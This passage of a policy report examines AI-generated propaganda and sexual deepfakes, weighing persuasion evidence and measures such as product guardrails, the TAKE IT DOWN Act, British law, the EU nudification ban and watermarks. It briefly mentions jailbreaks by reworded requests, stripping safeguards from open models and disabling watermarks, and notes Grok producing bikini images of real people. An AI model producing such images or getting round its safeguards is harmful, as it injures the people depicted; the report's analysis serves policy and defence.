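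On this view, better quality would not help much either, because a crude fake is enough for someone who wants to believe it. Personalised messages would also help little, because they have to reach their targets first and have shown limited effects. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that personalisation had a small effect.

Much of the evidence from real campaigns supports the argument about distribution. AI providers have exposed several operations that published a great deal but attracted hardly any readers. CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts saw few real users spreading content from the fake news outlets of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that had experimented with AI. Hanks reported in The Debrief that Goldstein, who found GPT-3 persuasive in an experiment, has warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI.

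But extra content can also make a claim more believable, because people tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting identical messages from many accounts, which also makes the accounts easy to catch. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers using AI to reword the message for each account. This would repeat the claim without the identical wording that makes the coordination obvious.

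Popular chatbots are a more serious challenge to the sceptics because they already have an audience. People ask them questions, including political ones, and whoever controls them could influence the answers. This threat comes mainly from companies and governments, since an anonymous propagandist with an altered model still has to persuade people to use it.

Demand also varies. In the first hours of a war, a convincing fake may meet a demand that nothing else can. The sceptics' argument is strongest for routine political articles, which were never scarce.

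It hardly applies to sexual images of real people, because many people who wanted such images lacked the skill to make them until the tools became easy to use. These images can also do harm without a large audience.

### What experiments miss

Everyone in the treatment group of an experiment sees the propaganda, which almost never happens outside one. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points among their readers. If one adult in 1,000 read such an article, and the effect was the same, agreement in the whole population would rise by

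19.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.02 percentage points

Even that assumes people read as attentively at home as they do when someone pays them. The British participants had to exchange only two messages with the chatbot to be paid but averaged seven turns over nine minutes, so many apparently found the conversation interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless doubt that people would choose such long, demanding discussions outside a survey. In a real campaign, opponents' arguments may also cancel some of the effect.

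A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a video moves 1% of its viewers by 30 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.3 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect. If a million people watched the video, it would strongly affect 10,000 of them, and one of them might attack somebody.

Goldstein and colleagues found that propaganda had fairly similar effects across party, age and other social categories. But people who are unusually isolated, angry or frightened can belong to any of these categories, so such a comparison would not show whether propaganda affects them differently.

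Persuasion experiments also measure effects only on the audience. If a hateful video changes no viewer's opinion, an experiment would show no effect, even if the people it attacks become afraid to go to their mosque or synagogue.

### Influence without deception

Some propaganda works even though nobody mistakes it for a photograph. *Generative Propaganda*, a study based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that deception was not the main purpose of using AI. The interviewees included Indian influencers, advertisers and political consultants who make such material. These Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, which reduced their legal risk, and aimed to persuade people openly.

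Similarly, nobody believes that a hateful cartoon showing a minority group as animals is a photograph, but it can still make contempt look like a joke that everyone shares. Better AI detection wouldn't prevent this, because viewers already know the image isn't real.

*Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. An angry viewer may share a clip without deciding whether it is real. The study also found that viewers' media literacy influenced how much deepfakes affected credibility and the intention to share.

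### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

Convincing fakes also give people an excuse to deny real recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was made with AI. Thousands of people were there, and many took their own pictures. A woman with the only recording of a threat or a beating has no such support if the man in it calls it a deepfake.

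Detection experiments show how easily people can doubt real footage. Viewers tested by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips AI-made, rising to about 52% for real footage of natural scenery. They called 57% of the AI clips AI-made. Half of all the clips were AI-made, and viewers gave that answer slightly less than half the time, so the averages don't support the researchers' view that people have a general bias toward assuming videos are synthetic.

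Even without any bias, people this inaccurate would mostly suspect real videos. Suppose someone sees 1,000 videos, 50 of them AI-made, and makes errors at the same rates as these viewers. They would suspect about 28 of the fakes and 342 of the real videos, so 92% of their suspicions would be wrong. Most people are presumably less suspicious outside a test, but the wide spread of fakes gives them reason to become more suspicious.

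Politicians can win back some support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found this in experiments that showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. The same claim did not help politicians when participants had seen the scandal on video. But the researchers ran these experiments before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so video may now be less effective against false denials.

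## Which measures have reduced the harm?

Better guardrails have reduced the harmful content some products will make, but no measure has clearly reduced the number of people harmed. The best study of the question covers 2025, when the US Congress passed a law against sharing non-consensual intimate images and the forum MrDeepFakes closed. It found that activity on three other forums rose afterwards. Stronger legal duties took effect in 2026. Since May, American platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours, and an EU ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December, so there is little evidence yet of their effects.

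Nearly all of these measures concern sexual images. The main new legal measure for hateful or deceptive content is a European requirement to mark AI-generated material.

### Guardrails inside products

Safeguards have most clearly reduced the harmful content that individual products generate. In OpenAI's own test, its checks caught 96% of prohibited images, and Grok stopped responding to most requests for bikini images after X restricted it. But it is unknown how many people give up after a refusal and how many switch to another product.

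Guardrails have done less to reduce harm from hate speech and deception than from sexual content. OpenAI's filters blocked far fewer hateful prompts than sexual ones. Most of the propaganda campaigns that providers banned already had few readers, so banning them did little to reduce exposure.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The Act immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made image. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The Act does not criminalise making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

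Platforms that host users' posts had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to give people a way to report such images, and to remove the images and copies of them within 48 hours, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. In May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had gone unanswered. These steps don't measure how much platforms removed. Judging the requirement's effect would require figures on how many requests platforms met in time and how often the same images reappeared.

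The deadline runs from the victim's request, so it doesn't help a woman who doesn't know the image exists. It also does little on 4chan, where posts usually disappear within days, after other users have had time to save the pictures.

A takedown duty can also miss pages that help people make fakes, because such pages may contain no fake image that anyone could ask a platform to remove. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, which they describe as roughly one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. But they found manipulated images online for only eight members, all of them women (about 3% of the women). For 22 members, they found a page that combined a biography or portrait with links to a nudification tool.

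### Did activity fall after MrDeepFakes closed?

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tested whether two events in spring 2025 reduced activity on 4chan and two forums they call Website A and Website B. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, which made it almost certain to become law, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. They followed the three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

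To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called a synthetic control. On each site, they took sections for other kinds of pornography and calculated the weighted mix whose weekly activity best matched that of the deepfake section before 28 April. If the match is close, the mix is a reasonable guide to how active the deepfake section would otherwise have been after that date. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake section's actual activity and that of the mix.

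| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | New posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
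| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The last column shows how likely each result would be by chance. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted that one, and ranked the sections by how far they departed from their controls. If the events made no difference, the fakes section on Website A would have a one in 27 chance of ranking first. On 4chan the chance is one in ten, which is weak evidence by the usual standards. The researchers still treat the 4chan result as significant because it was the strongest possible with so few sections to compare. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes its return to normal harder to interpret.

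Researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity around instead of suppressing it. However, their data end more than seven months before the takedown duties applied, so the study tests the effect of a new law and a closure, not of compulsory removal. It also can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, because they came only a week apart.

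The Act and the closure probably did not cause the whole increase. Website A began to exceed its control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. Better AI tools are another possible cause. Alibaba released the first of its open Wan 2 video models in late February 2025. The controls were made from posts of ordinary pornography, which better AI would increase much less than posts of fakes, so the method would attribute the extra growth to the Act and the closure.

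People leaving MrDeepFakes probably can't account for the whole gap. The site had 48,734 posts over seven years, according to figures Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, or about 134 a week. The gap on Website A alone was 737 a week. The site may have been busier near the end, but some of the activity seems to be new rather than moved from MrDeepFakes.

On Website B, posts labelled "Celebrities" fell while those labelled "AI-generated" rose, so some users may have changed how they labelled their posts. Whatever caused the increases, the study found no sign that the Act's passage and the closure had reduced activity on these sites.

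Such closures have had mixed results. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. After an American law led two large sex advertising sites to close in 2018, advertisements on offshore sites increased within months. But research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that some other bans reduced activity on the platforms that imposed them.

### Pressure on payment and hosting companies

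Suppliers can force a large site to change quickly, even when its owners are hard to sue. Civitai banned models of real people under this kind of pressure, although many of the models it removed survived elsewhere. The closure of MrDeepFakes may be another example. Supplier pressure works best on companies that want ordinary customers and card payments. It works less well on nudification services, which already disguise their payments, and forums where people make fakes for free have no payments to block.

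Companies that supply services to nudification sites have not used all their power to restrict them. On the day the EU ban took effect, Mantzarlis found sites still relying on Cloudflare and Google. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require payment companies, hosts, app stores and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also want search engines to drop all results for domains that authorities have seized, because 26 of the politicians they searched for still appeared in results for sites that had been removed.

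Such duties could make nudification services more expensive to run, but they could also make suppliers overcautious. Civitai's bans also covered some fetishes, and artists whose work is legal have no right to appeal a card company's decision.

### British law on making and requesting fakes

The law in England and Wales goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought these two offences into force in February 2026, after the outcry over Grok. The requesting offence suits forums such as 4chan, where people often choose a target and ask someone else to make the image.

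The government also said in January 2026 that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools, which would expose suppliers as well as customers to prosecution. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted British rules, like the American ones, require platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours.

The creation offence has applied for less than a year, too short a time to judge whether it deters people. It is likely to work best among people who know each other. A pupil who passes a fake around a school is fairly easy to identify and may not have realised that making it was a crime. Police have much less chance of finding a stranger who makes one on a private computer and never shares it.

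British regulators also have trouble enforcing the law against foreign sites. Ofcom fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act, which requires sites to reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, but 4chan disputes Ofcom's authority.

### What the EU ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

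A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system made for that purpose, as most nudification services are. Supplying a general image generator also breaks the ban if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

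The EU ban on AI nudification apps covers use as well as supply, but only where the user intends to make prohibited material. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that it applies to anyone who uses an app for that purpose. That description is probably too broad, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who used an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate would then fall under national criminal law.

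The definition of intimate parts is narrow too. The regulation's introduction excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity. The ban would therefore seem not to cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026, or a picture edited to remove a woman's hijab. Other laws may still protect the people in these pictures.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard?

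For a general model running on the provider's own computers, the regulation's introduction lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider must plan for foreseeable circumvention but doesn't have to stop every attempt. A jailbreak that needs only a reworded request would presumably count as foreseeable.

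Because the standard is tied to the state of the art, it rises as products improve. If one company's filters stop nearly all requests to undress people, a rival will struggle to argue that much weaker filters are reasonable. Regulators would still need to test both sets of filters on the same prompts, since companies' own tests are rarely comparable.

Open-weight models are harder to judge because the developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. The corrections required by the regulation therefore depend on how the developer released the model. The developer could still be expected to clean the training data and test the model before release, since those steps affect every copy.

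Responsibility can also pass to whoever changes the model. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the result as a new system. The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. It seems fair not to blame a developer for an adapter that a stranger trained later. The argument is weaker for a model that will undress someone on a plain request as soon as it is downloaded, because the user doesn't have to modify it.

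It is less clear what happens when a user combines a lawful base model with an adapter. Training the adapter may be a significant modification, but attaching it takes only a few clicks. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its statement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### The ban's first days

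The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But on 2 December, the ban's first day, only one of the ten biggest nudification sites, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to judge the ban from its first day, but most of the sites seem not to have used the months since July to comply.

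Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-made picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly asked users to confirm that they had consent. According to the regulation's introduction, a service made for intimate images should collect and demonstrate consent reliably, and ticking a box does little to demonstrate it.

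But the test could not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed an invented person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or set up a legal way to test the sites with pictures that real people have donated.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The AI Office supervises systems from companies that also develop the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms, so it should supervise Grok on X. National authorities handle most of the rest, including small nudification services that use models developed by others. Germany's authority has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban took effect, according to the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026).

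The Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps spreading through their services. This may produce results sooner than pursuing hidden owners, because these companies have offices in Europe and a lot to lose. Even perfect enforcement in Europe would leave most of the market in place, because the EU accounted for only about a sixth of visits to the ten sites in October (6.3 million of more than 38 million).

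### Labels and watermarks

The AI Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-made content, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Providers must mark synthetic text as well as images, sound and video, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

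AI-generated pictures and sound can carry a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that software can detect, or a provenance record, which is information attached to the file about where it came from and how it has changed. Taking a screenshot usually removes the provenance record. Watermarks survive more kinds of copying, but people can damage them by editing the file, and someone running an open-weight model may be able to switch the watermarking off. A picture with no mark may therefore still be AI-generated.

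Marks could still help platforms label deceptive content sooner. Misleading AI-made videos on X often go uncorrected for hours, and a platform that read marks automatically could label some of them as soon as they appeared. That would help only if the generator had added a mark and the platform displayed it. There is no good evidence yet that the new duties have reduced the number of people who believe or share fakes.

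Marking content as AI-generated does much less against fake nudes and racist cartoons, which harm people even when viewers know that AI made them. A watermark might still help police identify the generator.

Provenance records may be more useful for proving that something is real. If a camera signs a video as it records, the person who filmed an assault can answer a claim that AI made it. But if signed recordings became normal, people might doubt victims with older phones even more.

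### Objections to the new rules

The most practical objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that it could lead platforms to remove lawful images. The 48-hour deadline gives them little time to establish whether a picture is intimate, whom it shows and whether that person consented. They risk a penalty if they leave an illegal image up, but the Act protects them from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so the cautious choice is to delete whatever people report. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the Act passed that people could use it to remove lawful pornography or unflattering news pictures. Trump gave them some reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself too.

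Supporters can reply that leaving a fake nude online is a worse mistake than wrongly removing a post, because a platform can restore the post but nobody can recall an image that thousands of people have copied. This is a good argument for a short deadline, but it doesn't justify denying an appeal to people whose posts are removed, which Congress could add without slowing removals. Published figures on restored posts would show how common wrongful removal is.

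A ban on tools can also restrict lawful speech. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. The technology writer Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for the apps or Elon Musk, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's drafters tried to avoid this problem by limiting their ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. They also excluded changes that don't increase nudity or alter the sexual activity shown, so a performer's photographer can still brighten a picture.

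Satire remains a harder case. The EU ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, which protects much of the tradition of drawing rulers naked. It does prohibit a lifelike nude of a politician, even in an absurd setting, because the test of realism applies to the person and not the scene. This restricts satirists, but a lifelike nude can humiliate a politician whether or not anyone believes it, and satirists have other ways to make the same point.

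Checking consent also intrudes on privacy. The most reliable methods compare an identity document with a face, and few people would want to give either to a nudification service. Scanning private messages for illegal images would expose many innocent conversations to find the few that contain such images. Some measures avoid this trade-off. StopNCII, a free service for adults, turns an intimate image into a digital fingerprint on the victim's own device and shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms. However, it works only for pictures the victim has, and somebody with a nudification app can make a new one in seconds.
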